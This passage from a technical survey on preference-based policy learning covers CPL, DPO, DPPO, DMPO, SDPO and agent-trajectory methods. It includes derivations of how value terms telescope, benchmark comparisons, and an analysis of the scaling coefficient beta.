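Both responses share the prompt, so V\*(x) cancels from the comparison and the regret model becomes the Bradley-Terry model on rewards. If a KL penalty towards a reference policy replaces the bonus for randomness, the advantage becomes β log(π\*/π_ref), and substituting it gives the DPO loss. The term β log Z(x), which cancels in the derivation of DPO, is V\*(x), the value of the prompt.

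The KL penalty can also be used with longer segments, each of which is then scored by Σₜ γᵗ log(π(aₜ | sₜ)/π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)). Hejna and colleagues describe this variant as essentially a multi-step generalisation of DPO. They tested it, but their main results use no reference policy.

### Many policies with the same loss

The guarantee of recovering π\* assumes unlimited data. With a finite dataset, many policies can reach the same loss, and some put most of their probability on actions that appear in none of the comparisons.

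Suppose a policy is stored as a table with one entry, log π(a | s), for every state-action pair. The raw margin of a comparison is a weighted sum of these entries. The weight is γᵗ for a pair at step t of the preferred segment, −γᵗ for a pair at step t of the dispreferred segment, and zero for everything else. If each row of a matrix X holds the weights for one comparison, then X · log π lists all the raw margins. Any change u to the table that lies in the null space of X, meaning Xu = 0, leaves every margin and therefore the loss unchanged.

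The null space is usually very large. One kind of dataset in Hejna and colleagues' experiments has 20,000 segments of 64 steps, or up to 1.28 million distinct state-action pairs, but only 10,000 comparisons. If all the pairs are distinct, at least 1.27 million independent changes to the table have no effect on any margin. Comparing every pair of segments does not remove this freedom. With 2,500 segments there are about 3.1 million comparisons, but each row of X is the difference between two of the same 2,500 vectors, so at most 2,499 rows are independent. A neural network has less freedom than a table because its states share parameters, but it can still shift probability to actions outside the data.

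The probabilities in each state must still sum to 1, so any probability that actions in the data lose goes to actions missing from the data. DPO has the same weakness when the data lack some responses. This is a serious problem for a robot, because an untried action can lead to states for which the policy has no training.

CPL breaks these ties by multiplying the dispreferred segment's log-likelihood by a number λ between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, the margin becomes

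h_λ = log π(τ⁺) − λ log π(τ⁻)

If both log-likelihoods rise by c, h stays the same but h_λ rises by (1 − λ)c, which lowers the loss. Among policies with equal plain loss, the modified loss therefore favours those that give more probability to the actions in the data.

The first three steps of each example trajectory show the effect, using three from each because CPL's experiments compare segments of equal length. Each preferred step has log-probability −0.9 and each dispreferred step −1.1. Now add 0.1 to all six. With β = 0.1, the losses are:

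| | log π(τ⁺) | log π(τ⁻) | Plain loss | Loss with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | −2.7 | −3.3 | 0.664 | 0.747 |
| 0.1 added to every step | −2.4 | −3.0 | 0.664 | 0.739 |

The raw margin is 0.6 in both rows, so the plain loss does not change. With λ = 0.5, the margin rises from −1.05 to −0.90 and the loss falls. The added probability must come from actions that were available in these states but do not appear in the segments.

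Setting λ below 1 regularises the loss but generally moves its minimum to a policy other than π\*, even with unlimited data, so the guarantee of recovering π\* no longer applies. Hejna and colleagues also tried an extra term that rewards imitation of the data, and the variant with a reference policy, but λ worked best in their experiments. The plain loss stays the same when the log-likelihoods of both trajectories shift by the same amount. This also matters for language models, where the likelihood of preferred responses can fall during training.

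### Results on simulated robot arms

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does things like open a drawer or press a button. They trained policies partway, aiming for a success rate of about 50%, and recorded 2,500 episodes from each. The actual rates ranged from 16% on the button task to 60% on the drawer task. From these recordings they sampled segments of 64 steps and built two kinds of dataset:

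- **Dense:** 2,500 segments, with a label for every possible pair.
- **Sparse:** 20,000 segments, with 10,000 comparisons in total.

Hejna and colleagues generated the labels with a program. They trained a separate agent to 100% success, used its value estimates to calculate each segment's regret, and labelled the segment with less regret as preferred. The experiment therefore tests how well CPL learns when its model of preferences is right, not whether people judge by regret. The labels were also approximate, because several methods that should in theory give the same estimate of the advantage gave different ones in practice.

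The main competitor was P-IQL, which fits a reward model to the preferences and then trains a policy with Implicit Q-Learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm for recorded data. P-IQL assumes that preferences follow summed reward, but the regret-based labels should not have disadvantaged it much, because A\* as a reward preserves the optimal policy and gives useful feedback at every step. Both methods learned either from numerical descriptions of the scene or from 64 × 64 images.

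| Input | Labels | Success rate of CPL compared with P-IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Dense | CPL's advantage larger than with sparse labels |
| Numerical | Sparse | CPL ahead of all offline baselines on 5 of 6 tasks |
| Images | Dense | CPL ahead on 4 of 6 tasks, tied on 1 |
| Images | Sparse | Similar on most tasks |

With numerical inputs and sparse labels, CPL's lead was especially large on pressing a button, picking an object from a bin and sweeping an object into a hole. When the inputs were images, P-IQL closed much of the gap. Hejna and colleagues say this is because randomly shifted copies of the images helped it learn better value estimates.

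PPO did not consistently beat CPL, even though it collected 3.84 million additional state-action pairs in the simulator. These brought its total to 25 times the data in CPL's dense datasets and 4 times the data in the sparse ones. Hejna and colleagues spent a lot of time tuning PPO and found it very sensitive to the strength of the KL penalty. CPL also had higher success rates than policies trained to imitate only the best recorded episodes, so it did more than copy good behaviour from the data.

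CPL had fewer parameters and trained faster than P-IQL because it trains only a policy, whereas P-IQL also needs a reward model and two value networks. On images, CPL had 2.1 million parameters and P-IQL had 9.6 million. Training for 200,000 steps on one GPU took 10.2 hours with CPL and 16.5 hours with P-IQL.

More comparisons per segment improved CPL on every task except sliding a plate. P-IQL benefited less and sometimes got worse. On the door task, its reward model fitted the labels almost perfectly with 2 comparisons per segment but not with 16. Hejna and colleagues tuned both methods on 10,000 comparisons and kept the same settings for larger datasets, so unsuitable settings may explain some of P-IQL's decline.

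All the success rates come from the best point on each method's averaged learning curve. This favors supervised methods like CPL, which can overfit if trained too long. Someone training a real robot would need another way to decide when to stop.

### DPPO and real human labels

Before CPL, An, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, had arrived at a very similar loss without any theory of regret. Their method, DPPO, measures how far the policy's actions are from the actions in a segment. The distance d(π, τ) is the expected Euclidean distance between the policy's action and the recorded one, averaged over the steps. The loss for a pair is

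−log σ( λ · d(π, τ⁻) − d(π, τ⁺) )

which pulls the policy towards the preferred segment and pushes it away from the dispreferred one. The coefficient λ does the same job as in CPL, and Hejna and colleagues took it from this paper. The similarity goes further. In MetaWorld, CPL's policy is a normal distribution with fixed variance, for which Hejna and colleagues compute log π(a | s) as the negative squared distance between the policy's mean action and a. In that case CPL compares distances too, though it squares them and sums over the steps.

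An and colleagues had only 100 to 500 human labels per task and much larger sets of unlabelled trajectories, so they trained a network to predict which of two segments a person would prefer and used its predictions to label more pairs. The network compares two whole segments and never scores a single step, so it is not a reward model. An extra penalty keeps the prediction close to 50% when two segments overlap almost entirely, since a person could hardly tell them apart.

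Hejna and colleagues used the same code and preference predictor to test CPL on human labels from D4RL, a benchmark for learning from recorded data. The tasks are to make a simulated two-legged walker or one-legged hopper move forward. Preference Transformer (PT), another two-stage method, fits a transformer as the reward model and then applies Implicit Q-Learning. The scores are normalised returns, and higher is better. The DPPO column comes from An and colleagues' paper, and the other columns come from Hejna and colleagues' paper.

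| Dataset | Human labels | P-IQL | PT | CPL | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 | 108.6 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 | 50.9 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 | 107.2 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 | 73.2 |

CPL scores well above both two-stage methods on one dataset, far below them on another, and close to PT on the remaining two. Hejna and colleagues suspect that CPL did badly on the walker's medium-replay data because one person labelled it using rules planned in advance, which may not match regret. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

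CPL and DPPO are within three points of each other on every dataset. On these tasks, at least, deriving the loss from regret seems to have made little practical difference compared with measuring distances between actions.

The comparison with two-stage methods depends a lot on who ran the baseline. On the walker's medium-replay data, An and colleagues report an average of 43.3 for PT, with a standard deviation of 39.8 across five runs, while Hejna and colleagues report 76.6 for the same method. DPPO's score of 50.9 is higher than the first figure but far below the second. With so much variation, results from four datasets are not enough to tell whether direct methods learn better from human labels.

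DPPO made its largest gains on a task in which a robotic hand with 24 degrees of freedom manipulates a pen. It averaged 75.7 on the task's two datasets, compared with 48.0 for PT and 52.6 for Implicit Q-Learning with the true rewards. An and colleagues suggest that value estimates are hard to learn when actions have so many dimensions.

### Later work in control and robotics

Later papers change the model of regret, the kind of feedback or the source of the comparisons. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) argue that existing methods wrongly assume that an optimal policy produced the trajectories. Their version of regret accounts for the policy that generated the data, and they report significant improvements on continuous control tasks, where actions are real numbers such as joint torques.

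*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) applies the same contrast of log-probabilities to pairs of actions in a single state, again without a reference policy. It proves that the loss recovers the optimal policy of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with Q\* as the score. This agrees with CPL for one-step segments, since V\*(s) cancels when both actions start from the same state.

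On six simulated control tasks, the Dual-Feedback Actor algorithm matched or exceeded Soft Actor-Critic, a standard maximum-entropy method. However, it generated its own preferences by comparing Q-values learned from numerical rewards, so these runs do not show that preferences can replace rewards. A grid-world experiment gives better evidence on that point, because simulated raters provided the preferences by comparing the total reward of trajectories. The environment reversed the agent's chosen move 40% of the time. Dual-Feedback Actor learned faster than a reward model combined with PPO and came close to PPO with the true rewards. So a loss of this form can work even if raters judge by outcomes that depend partly on luck. However, each label in the main comparison was the majority vote of 500 simulated raters, which made the labels unusually clean.

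Pairwise preferences alone don't express safety well, because the better of two segments may still be unsafe. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, therefore combine the reference-policy version of CPL with a label that marks each segment as safe or unsafe. Their method, PreSa, scores each segment by its summed log-ratio. A safety loss pushes the scores of safe segments above the data average and those of unsafe segments below it, and training minimizes the preference loss with this safety loss as a constraint. On continuous control tasks with synthetic and human feedback, they report safer policies with higher rewards than earlier methods, including some that had access to the true rewards and costs.

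*Preference-Based Policy Optimization from Sparse-Reward Offline Dataset* (Qiu et al., 2026) applies a contrastive preference loss to recorded data in which rewards are rare. Value-based methods tend to overestimate the value of actions that such data do not cover. Qiu et al. report that the contrastive loss reduces this bias and that their method substantially outperforms earlier ones on sparse-reward benchmarks.

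## Multi-step tasks and trajectories of unequal length

DPO's unknown normalising term, β log Z(x), cancels because DPO treats each response as a single choice and both responses share a prompt. An agent that shops on a website makes many choices, and the site responds after each one. Each state has its own normalising term, and two attempts at a task rarely take the same number of steps. DPO's loss is correct for whole trajectories only if these extra terms also cancel.

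### How the state values cancel

*From r to Q* repeats the derivation one token at a time. The objective is RLHF's penalised reward, so the values V\* and Q\* now include the KL penalty on all choices still to come. With deterministic transitions and no discounting,

Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V\*(sₜ₊₁)

The optimal policy has the same form as in CPL's derivation, with the reference policy added:

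π\*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp( Q\*(s, a)/β ) / Z(s), where β log Z(s) = V\*(s)

Taking logarithms and substituting for Q\* gives

β log( π\*(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V\*(sₜ₊₁) − V\*(sₜ)

Each step now involves two unknown values. But every state between the first and the last contributes its value twice, with opposite signs. Over three steps, the values add up to

[V\*(s₁) − V\*(s₀)] + [V\*(s₂) − V\*(s₁)] + [V\*(s₃) − V\*(s₂)] = V\*(s₃) − V\*(s₀)

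A sum that collapses like this is said to telescope. If the trajectory ends in a terminal state, where no further reward is possible, the last value is zero. The total reward is then

R(τ) = β · Σₜ log( π\*(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) ) + V\*(s₀)

Two trajectories that start from the same state share V\*(s₀), so this term cancels in the Bradley-Terry model and leaves the DPO loss unchanged. This holds exactly even when the trajectories differ in length, because V\*(s₀) enters once per trajectory, not once per step. In the example pair, the total rewards implied by the policy therefore differ by exactly the scaled margin of 0.09, with no correction for length.

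With discounting, the values still telescope if the loss weights the log-ratio at step t by γᵗ, as in CPL. An unweighted sum would leave (1 − γ) times the value of each intermediate state.

### Random transitions and early stops

The proof needs deterministic transitions, a shared start and a terminal end. When transitions are random, Q\* contains the average value of the next state, but the trajectory records the state that actually occurred. Call the difference luck:

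εₜ = V\*(sₜ₊₁) − E[ V\*(s′) | sₜ, aₜ ]

where s′ is the random next state. Without any of the three conditions, the total reward is

R(τ) = β · Σₜ log( π\*(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) ) + V\*(s₀) − V\*(s_T) + Σₜ εₜ

DPO's loss omits the last three terms. V\*(s₀) does not cancel if the two trajectories start in different states, and V\*(s_T) is not zero if a segment stops before the task is over. Suppose the dispreferred trajectory in the example is a three-step excerpt that ends in a state with value 0.5, while the preferred one runs to the end. This adds 0.5 to the difference in total reward, and the scaled margin of 0.09 omits this 0.5.

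Luck can lead training to favour the worse action, even though it averages to zero for each action. Suppose a safe action always scores 0.6, while a gamble scores 1 on 55% of attempts and 0 otherwise. If the labels rank attempts by score, the gamble wins 55% of the comparisons. The loss is then lowest at a scaled margin of 0.2 in favour of the gamble, although the safe action scores higher on average.

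The problem also arises when a derivation treats the whole trajectory as one choice. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey et al., 2026) writes the optimal distribution over trajectories as the reference distribution multiplied by exp(R(τ)/β), with a single normalising term per question. These trajectories include the responses of tools and of a verifier. If those responses are random, no policy can in general produce this distribution, because the distribution raises the probability of search results that lead to high reward, and a policy controls only its own actions.

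These leftover terms don't matter if the labels reflect regret, as CPL assumes, but agent datasets usually rank trajectories by their final score. *From r to Q* suggests that DPO on full trajectories could use feedback on the final answer to teach web-browsing agents to explore optimally. Its theorem supports this for a website that always responds to a click the same way, but live websites change.

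### DMPO and the occupancy measure

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, start from the premise that the normalising term Z(s) cannot cancel over several turns because it depends on the state. They reach this premise by applying the single-turn solution, π\* = π_ref · exp(r)/Z, to later turns. In a multi-step task, Q\* should replace r in that formula, and the terms then telescope if transitions are deterministic. Transitions are deterministic in the paper's task description, which makes the next state a function of the current state and action. The premise is therefore wrong for the setting they define, at least when both trajectories run to the end.

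Their method, DMPO, changes the objective. The occupancy measure d^π(s, a) is the discounted share of its time that policy π spends in state s taking action a. DMPO replaces the KL penalty on action probabilities with a KL penalty between d^π and the reference policy's occupancy measure. Treating d as a free distribution gives

d\*(s, a) = d_ref(s, a) · exp( r(s, a)/β ) / Z

Here Z is the same constant for all states. Solving for the reward gives r(s, a) = β log(d\*/d_ref) + β log Z, so every step's reward includes the term β log Z. These terms add up to different totals in trajectories of different lengths, so they don't cancel when the trajectories are compared. This problem does not arise with the telescoping sum. DMPO fixes it by dividing each trajectory's discounted reward by 1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1) before applying the Bradley-Terry model. Each side then contains β log Z once, and the two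 terms cancel.

The occupancy of a late state depends on every action that led there, so log(d^π/d_ref) at step t is the sum of the action log-ratios up to and including t. The transition probabilities cancel. Collecting the terms for each action gives the raw margin

h = Σₜ φ(t, T⁺) · log( π(aₜ⁺ | sₜ⁺)/π_ref(aₜ⁺ | sₜ⁺) ) − Σₜ φ(t, T⁻) · log( π(aₜ⁻ | sₜ⁻)/π_ref(aₜ⁻ | sₜ⁻) )

φ(t, T) = γᵗ · (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T)

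where T⁺ and T⁻ are the two lengths and t starts at 0. The first action always has weight 1, and later actions have less.

The formula for d\* also has a flaw, because it can give a distribution that is not the occupancy measure of any policy. For example, a task might have two turns, no discounting and a reward of 1 for the right final action, which the reference policy chooses half the time. With β = 1, the formula gives the second turn 0.5e + 0.5, or about 1.86, times the weight of the first. But the agent reaches each turn exactly once per episode, so any policy's occupancy measure gives the two turns equal weight. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the optimum may be unattainable and call their loss a good approximation.

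They also describe the loss as length-normalised, which is only partly true. As γ approaches 1, the weights become (T − t)/T and add up to (T + 1)/2. DMPO averages over steps, but it averages running totals, and these grow with the length of the trajectory. The example pair shows the effect:

| Loss | Total weight, 6 steps | Total weight, 3 steps | Raw margin h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum (DPO) | 6 | 3 | 0.90 |
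| DMPO, γ → 1 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.55 |
| DMPO, γ = 0.5 | 1.90 | 1.57 | 0.35 |
| DMPO, γ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

With γ near 1, the longer trajectory still has 1.75 times the weight of the shorter one, compared with 2 times under DPO. For smaller γ, the total weight cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the discount is the main limit on the effect of length. At γ = 0, length has no effect, but only because the loss excludes everything after the first action.

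Shi and colleagues tested DMPO on WebShop (a simulated shopping site), ScienceWorld (a text game of school experiments), and ALFWorld (a text game of household chores). They used expert trajectories as the preferred examples and trajectories from a model trained to imitate the experts as the dispreferred ones. In the setting where the dispreferred trajectories were noisy, full of repeated actions and meaningless words, DMPO beat DPO in 8 of 10 comparisons across two 7-billion-parameter models, but by at most 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored lower in the other two, by up to 0.041.

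In the other setting, they removed the noisy trajectories and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the rest. The main baseline was Exploration-based Trajectory Optimization (ETO), which lets the agent explore, pairs its failed trajectories with better ones, and applies the plain DPO loss to whole trajectories. The PPO scores come from the ETO paper.

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new tasks |
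|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.631 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
| PPO | 0.642 | 0.594 | 0.517 |
| ETO | 0.698 | 0.685 | 0.611 |
| DMPO | 0.701 | 0.724 | 0.617 |

Both preference methods clearly improve on imitation. The difference between them is small except on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, and DMPO had an extra setting to tune, γ, with ten candidate values.

The best evidence for DMPO's weights comes from a test in which Shi and colleagues sorted the noisy trajectories into three groups by length. On ScienceWorld, DPO's performance fell quickly as the dispreferred trajectories got longer, while DMPO's held up. On WebShop, a small γ worked best with noisy data and a larger one with clean data. These results fit a simple explanation that needs no occupancy measure: the late steps of a noisy failure are mostly useless, and DMPO gives them little weight.

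### Segments of equal length

Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, keep DMPO's occupancy measure but argue that dividing by the discounted length is a heuristic without a proof, and that DMPO counts γ twice, once in the occupancy measure and once in the sum of rewards. They instead compare segments with the same number of turns, so β log Z appears equally often on both sides and cancels without any division. The loss is the DPO loss summed over the turns of the two segments.

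The complaint about the division is fair, since the Bradley-Terry model does not imply that people or scoring programs judge trajectories by their average reward. The complaint about γ is weaker, because the factor γᵗ in the occupancy measure cancels in the ratio d^π/d_ref, leaving only the preference model's discount in the loss. Whether that discount is realistic depends on the labels.

SDPO's derivation also has a gap. Substituting its occupancy ratio into its preference model produces running totals again, so the turns in a three-turn segment should have weights of 3, 2 and 1, but the published loss weights all turns equally.

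Telescoping justifies equal weights without the occupancy measure, and it shows that equal length is the wrong condition. Complete trajectories from a shared start don't need to have the same length. When segments stop early, a V\*(s_T) term remains for each one, and these terms can differ even when the lengths match. If the labels reflect regret, SDPO's loss is correct for truncated segments and is the reference-policy version of CPL applied to segments with a shared start. Telescoping also gives ETO's plain sum a better theoretical basis than the DMPO and SDPO papers suggest, as long as the environment is close to deterministic and the episodes are complete.

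Still, SDPO works well in practice, probably because of how it builds its pairs. Ma and colleagues used SOTOPIA, in which two agents with private goals negotiate, cooperate or compete in conversation. GPT-4o rates how far each achieves its goal, from 0 to 10, and the quality of the relationship, from −5 to 5. The method builds a pair in three steps:

1. GPT-4o reads a session with a goal score below 7 and picks a turn where the agent went wrong.
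2. The agent replays the conversation five times from just before that turn, and the best replay becomes the preferred session if it beats the original.
3. GPT-4o selects the turns that made the replay better, and the method takes equally many turns from the original.

Ma and colleagues point out that a session sampled from scratch may score higher only because the other speaker behaved differently. This is the luck term εₜ, and replaying the session from the error reduces its effect.

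With Llama-3.1-8B talking to a copy of itself, imitation reached a goal score of 7.81, single-turn DPO 7.95, DMPO 8.28, ETO 8.29 and SDPO 8.56. DMPO and ETO used the same pairs, so DMPO's weights made no difference here. Each score comes from a single test run. The most informative experiment varied which turns entered the loss:

| Preferred turns | Dispreferred turns | Goal score |
|---|---|---|
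| 1 | 1 | 7.95 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.40 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.34 |
| Chosen by GPT-4o | Same number | 8.56 |
| All from the error on | All from the error on | 8.19 |
| 3 | 1 | 7.77 |
| 5 | 3 | 8.07 |
| 1 | 3 | Training collapsed |
| 3 | 5 | Training collapsed |

Training collapsed only when the dispreferred segment was longer. Ma and colleagues attribute the poor results with unequal lengths to the leftover Z, but a constant offset changes only how strongly a pair counts, which doesn't readily explain this asymmetry. A more direct explanation is that lowering the log-likelihood of every turn by c raises the raw margin by c times the number of extra dispreferred turns. If every pair has two extra dispreferred turns, the policy can reduce the loss by making every turn less likely. Doing so reduces the loss less when lengths vary from pair to pair in both directions, as they can when all remaining turns are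 included.

### Credit assignment

An agent may take forty good steps and one bad one. Credit assignment means working out which steps helped or hurt the outcome. The optimal policy already contains this information, because its scaled log-ratio at each step equals r(sₜ, aₜ) + V\*(sₜ₊₁) − V\*(sₜ). Suppose the only reward is 1 for completing a purchase, and finding the right product raises the value of the state from 0.3 to 0.8. That step has a scaled log-ratio of 0.5 even though it earns no reward.

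Training starts far from this optimum. For one pair, the plain loss gives every step the same weight, so it raises the likelihood of every action in τ⁺ and lowers the likelihood of every action in τ⁻, including the good ones. Credit assignment therefore has to come from comparing many pairs. If an action occurs equally often in successes and failures, the increases and decreases roughly cancel, while a real mistake occurs mostly in failures, so its likelihood falls.

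*From r to Q* gives some evidence that this happens in text. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on Reddit summaries scored a correct summary of a post and an altered one. The post described a $38,000 offer for an entry-level job, which the altered summary changed to a $250,000 offer for a management job. The per-token implicit rewards changed mainly at the false details. However, the paper shows only a few such examples, and short summaries with planted errors are much easier than long agent trajectories.

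Shared prefixes make the problem easier. If two trajectories begin with the same k steps, the log-ratios of those steps are identical and cancel from both h and its gradient, so the comparison effectively starts at the first action that differs. Length-dependent weights break this cancellation. If the two example trajectories shared their second action, DMPO with γ near 1 would weight it by 5/6 in the six-step trajectory and 2/3 in the three-step one, so training would make the action more likely merely because the preferred trajectory is longer.

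Text from the environment is another source of error. A web agent's trajectory is mostly web pages, and a language model assigns probabilities to those tokens as well as its own. The page tokens are not the agent's actions, so the loss must mask them by leaving their log-probabilities out of the sum while keeping the text as context. Without masking, a shift of only 0.001 per token over a 500-token page would add 0.5 to a trajectory's log-ratio, more than half the example's raw margin. The policy would also learn to predict the pages that successful agents happened to see. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds its ratio from the agent's turns alone. It also gives more weight to turns in which the reference policy was less confident, on the grounds that that policy has already learned the others.

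### Choosing which steps to compare

Several methods from 2026 try to focus the loss on the steps that matter. *When and What to Teach* trains web agents on a stream of tasks. When the student, a model with 3 billion parameters, fails a task, GPT-4o may attempt it as the teacher, and a successful attempt becomes the preferred trajectory. The full method keeps only three or four turns from each trajectory, choosing the teacher's turns that are least likely under the student and the turns in the student's failed attempt that it is most likely to repeat. It also skips the teacher on tasks that the teacher would probably fail.

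On MiniWoB, a set of simple web tasks, the student solved 30 of 125 tasks without training, 37.5 on average with DPO on whole trajectories, and 40.5 with the full method. On the harder TimeWarp tasks, it solved 14, 41 and 39 of 150. The full method cut training compute by about half on MiniWoB and by two-thirds on TimeWarp. The telescoping argument no longer applies, because the selected turns need not be consecutive, but discarding the other turns did little or no harm to DPO's results. With SimPO, the full method solved four fewer tasks on each benchmark than training on whole trajectories.

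Other methods line up the steps of the two trajectories. Truong and colleagues match each preferred state with a similar dispreferred one and apply a DPO loss to each matched pair of actions. This gives feedback at every step, but the matched states have different values, so V\*(s) no longer cancels.

In *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) train phone agents to suit users who put either privacy or convenience first. Privacy-first and convenience-first trajectories for the same task typically share their opening steps, then diverge when the privacy-first agent refuses a permission or later logs out. The method pads the shorter trajectory with "no action" placeholders, ignores positions where the preferred trajectory has a placeholder, and gives more weight to privacy-related steps.

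A combined measure of how well behaviour fits the user rose from 31.9 with DPO to 46.2, while the rate of correct steps stayed at about 65%. Without the step weights, the combined measure was 35.5, so most of the gain depends on them. The agent behaved differently for the two kinds of user on 66.7% of tasks, compared with 59.3% for DPO. These percentages match 18 and 16 out of 27 tasks, so the difference is probably two tasks. A summed loss would not have needed the padding.

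The narrowest comparison is between two actions in one state. It stays exact even if transitions are random, as long as the label reflects the expected consequences of each action. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) gets such labels without executing anything in the environment, by assuming that the expert is right. At each state in an expert trajectory, the current model proposes four actions. The method discards any that are equivalent to the expert's and uses the most probable of the rest as the dispreferred action. The log-probabilities cover only the action's tokens, and an extra imitation term keeps the expert's action likely.

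On the retail tasks of τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer and calls tools, they compared this with ETO and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores groups of attempts at the same task. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over three runs, for Qwen3.5 models of three sizes:

| Method | 2B | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 18.0 | 20.4 | 21.7 |
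| Imitation with augmented data | 22.1 | 26.5 | 23.8 |
| ETO | 28.5 | 32.6 | 20.9 |
| GRPO | 32.1 | 35.4 | 40.0 |
| Agentic-DPO | 35.2 | 38.5 | 41.4 |

Agentic-DPO roughly matched GRPO on the largest model, and its training steps took 1.6 times as long as imitation steps, compared with 13.6 times for GRPO. Chen and Yuille attribute ETO's result on the 9B model, which had a standard deviation of 11.8, to the high variance of learning from full trajectories. But on the two smaller models, ETO clearly beat imitation and had a standard deviation of about 2, so the evidence of instability comes from only one model.

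The comparison also changes more than the number of steps. Agentic-DPO trains on data augmented by rewriting each trajectory in several formats. This augmentation alone raised the 2B model's accuracy on StableToolBench, a test of tool use, from 57.1% to 83.4%, and the full method reached 90.9%. Accuracy fell to 72.5% without the imitation term during preference training. Without the initial round of imitation, it fell to zero because the model's output no longer had a valid format.

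Single-step comparisons have two weaknesses that comparing whole trajectories avoids. An action that differs from the expert's may be just as good, but the loss still lowers its likelihood. The model also trains only in states that the expert visited, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Chen and Yuille acknowledge the second limitation and expect online interaction to remain useful for tasks that require exploration well beyond the expert data.

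## What the scaling coefficient does

In the derivation of DPO, the scaling coefficient β is the weight on the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In the loss it multiplies the raw margin, so it also affects how strongly each pair changes the policy and how long that effect lasts. The documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, an open-source implementation, says in one place that β controls the strength of the preference signal and in another that a higher β means less deviation from the reference model. Both descriptions are right, but they apply at different points in training.

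### The three roles of β

The first role of the scaling coefficient β is to weight the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. At the optimum, a reward difference of Δr between two responses shifts the log-ratio of their probabilities by Δr/β relative to the reference policy, so doubling β halves the shift.

β also affects the size of the gradient. The slope of the DPO loss with respect to the raw margin h has size β · σ(−βh). At the start of training h is zero, so the size is β/2, which is 0.05 for β = 0.1 and 0.25 for β = 0.5. The larger β, which should keep the policy closer to the reference, therefore makes this gradient five times as large on the first step.

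Optimisers remove much of this difference. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop, and Hugging Face's trainer uses AdamW by default. Both divide each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, which largely cancels a constant factor. The factor still matters if β differs between pairs, or if the loss also has a term that β does not multiply, such as an imitation term.

Third, β sets the raw margin at which the loss flattens, which is of order 1/β. The weight σ(−βh) drops to 0.1 when βh reaches about 2.2, which happens at a raw margin of about 22 for β = 0.1 and 4.4 for β = 0.5. The table gives the size of the slope at several margins.

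| Raw margin h | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0050 | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 (example pair) | 0.0050 | 0.048 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.0049 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 0.0045 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |
| 50 | 0.0038 | 0.0007 | almost 0 |

At a margin of about 5, the loss is equally steep with β = 0.1 and β = 0.5, and beyond that it is steeper with the smaller value. With β = 0.01, the slope has barely changed even at a margin of 50. A loss with such a small β behaves much like an unweighted one, and Rafailov and colleagues blamed the lack of weighting for the degenerate text of their unlikelihood baseline.

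### The margin that minimises the loss

Solving the earlier condition σ(βh) = p, where p is the share of raters who prefer τ⁺, gives the raw margin that minimises the DPO loss on a pair:

h\* = logit(p) / β, where logit(p) = log( p / (1 − p) )

For p = 0.8 the logit is log 4, or 1.39. At β = 0.1 the optimal raw margin is 13.9, which means the policy has to multiply the reference policy's odds of τ⁺ over τ⁻ by about a million. At β = 0.5 the margin is 2.8 and the factor is 16. The lowest possible loss on the pair is 0.50 in both cases, so comparing losses across runs does not show which β is better.

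### When all the labels agree

As p approaches 1, logit(p) goes to infinity, and so does logit(p)/β for any fixed β. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty therefore gets weaker as preferences get closer to unanimous. If every rater prefers τ⁺, the optimal policy gives τ⁻ a probability of zero, however large β is.

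A dataset with one label per pair is unanimous by construction. If 80% of raters would prefer τ⁺, the preference rate observed from a single label is still either 100% or 0%. Three labels would still all agree 52% of the time. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) reports that HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, has 6,766 comparisons for 6,765 prompts after ties are removed, so there is almost never a second label to correct the first.

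RLHF fits its reward model to the same labels, so in principle it has the same problem. Azar and colleagues argue that it avoids this in practice because the reward model underfits. The best-fitting rewards would be infinite, but regularisation keeps the learned rewards finite. If the learned reward gap is 3, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 95%, the second stage has a finite optimum at a raw margin of 3/β. That margin is 30 at β = 0.1 and 6 at β = 0.5, so β again controls its size. DPO has no separate reward model, so it doesn't benefit from this underfitting.

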